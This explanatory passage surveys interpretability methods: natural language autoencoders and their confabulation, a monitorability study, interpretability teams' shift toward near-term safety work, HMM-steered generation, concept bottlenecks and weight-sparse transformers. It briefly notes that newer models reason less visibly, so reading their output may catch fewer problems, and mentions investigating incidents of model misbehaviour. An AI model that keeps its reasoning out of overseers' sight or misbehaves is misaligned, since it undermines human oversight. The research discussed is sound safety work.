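The newest approach trains a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *LatentQA* describes an earlier version, in which a model learns to answer questions about activations by training on examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for known answers by training two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor predicts the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the squared error between the original and reconstructed activations. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

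These texts have helped solve real problems. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The texts mentioned the other language long before the model used it, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

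They also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the output. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activation changed the rhyme about half the time.

However, the training does not reward true statements. Suppose a model has only two activations, one for French text and one for German. If the verbaliser writes "poetry" for the first and "law" for the second, the reconstructor can learn this code and recover both activations perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discouraged such codes by first training the verbaliser on ordinary summaries. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction quality only slightly, so there was little sign of a hidden code. The texts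 still made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and this rate stayed about the same throughout training. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this. For each of 40 conversations, a scoring model compared the true account of an activation with eight alternatives. The true account scored better in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described other activations, but in only 56% to 64% (chance is 50%) when they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims.

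More training does not necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that scores on all their main tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the texts became worse at revealing a model's mathematical reasoning and the period in which a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims for the last 50 steps made the texts considerably more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the texts vague. This reward covers only claims that someone can check against the input, not claims about what the model was "thinking".

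In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. Their reconstructor predicts a distribution of activations that fit a text, so it can distinguish two texts that imply the same average activation but different spreads. The new objective slowed the growth of false claims without making the texts less informative.

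The descriptions of activations contain information that the model does not report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. The model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the documents. But they also cite a study in which several methods based on activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation because people often want an explanation so that they can tell what would have happened otherwise.

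In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Another is the need to investigate incidents where models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams still pursue post-hoc explanation, but they now judge it by whether it solves particular problems.

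### Comparing the two approaches

| | Readable generative model | Post-hoc explanation of an opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The parameters are the actual calculation | Uncertain for individual claims, so each needs a separate test |
| Completeness | Complete, but often too long to read | Partial |
| Exactness | Exact marginals and conditionals | Mostly approximate |
| Cost | A worse fit to complex data | Training a second model, running it and checking its claims |
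| Scale | Hundreds of thousands of hidden states, but far behind neural models on images and text | Already in use on the strongest language models, but too expensive for every word of a long transcript |

Faithfulness in the table means faithfulness to the model. A readable model can still be wrong about the world, and its hidden states may not be unique or meaningful. For a medical or financial dataset with a few dozen columns, it makes sense to try a readable model first and measure how much likelihood it loses. For a text generator, a post-hoc explanation is a good way to find hypotheses, but they need independent confirmation. In the Russian case, the faulty training data provided it.

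### A readable copy that steers a language model

Some methods combine the two approaches. Honghua Zhang, Meihua Dang and colleagues introduced one of them in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023). They train a hidden Markov model on text sampled from a language model, then use this copy to make the original obey a constraint $\alpha$, such as including certain words. The next word comes from

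$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t},\alpha)\;\propto\; p_{\text{LM}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})\; p_{\text{HMM}}(\alpha\mid x_{\le t+1})$$

Suppose a sentence must eventually include "frisbee", and the language model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "dog" 0.4. If the hidden Markov model copy estimates that "frisbee" will follow with probability 0.05 after "cat" and 0.3 after "dog", the products are 0.03 and 0.12. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give "dog" a probability of 0.8. The hidden Markov model can compute such estimates exactly, but the language model alone cannot, because it would have to sum over every possible continuation.

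A 2024 successor called Ctrl-G handles any constraint that a finite automaton (a simple machine with a fixed set of states) can check. With Ctrl-G, a seven-billion-parameter language model met constraints in a text-editing task more often than GPT-4 did.

The copy reveals little about how the original model works. It can also be a poor imitation, as the circuits trained on GPT-2's sentences were. Steering with a poor copy makes the text less natural, but the finished text still obeys the constraint because the copy gives zero probability to any word that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy.

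The method is therefore interpretable in the sense that it gives exact answers about a substitute for the language model. The substitute's hidden states need not correspond to anything in the language model itself. The language model's weights do not change, so it loses no capability when used without the constraint. The method requires training the substitute and running it at every word.

### Concept bottlenecks

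*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) describes image generators with one readable layer. Part of this layer must predict concepts that people have labelled, such as whether a face is smiling, and the rest of the network builds the image from the layer's output. A user can change a concept and see how the image changes. In some tests, changing concepts this way was ten times as effective as other ways of steering the image.

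Labelled concepts never describe a whole picture, so the layer also has an unlabelled part. Training pushes the two parts to be orthogonal, but, as with the bits in the XOR data, this does not make them independent, so information about a smile could remain in the unlabelled part. The model is interpretable only at this layer and only for the chosen concepts, and the networks before and after it are as opaque as usual. Image quality appears to drop only slightly, but the method needs labels for every concept.

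### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI researchers tried to make the whole network easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models in which most weights had to be zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, so a person could trace them.

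The researchers chose simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its performance. The remaining circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with a similar training loss, and some were small enough to explain completely.

These models are interpretable in that a person can follow the mechanism for a particular task. Their weights can be negative and they do not provide exact marginals, so they are not probabilistic graphical models. Someone also has to find each circuit after training, and the circuits explain only the chosen tasks.

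The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with similar capability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser produced simpler circuits but a less capable model. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and simplicity, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.
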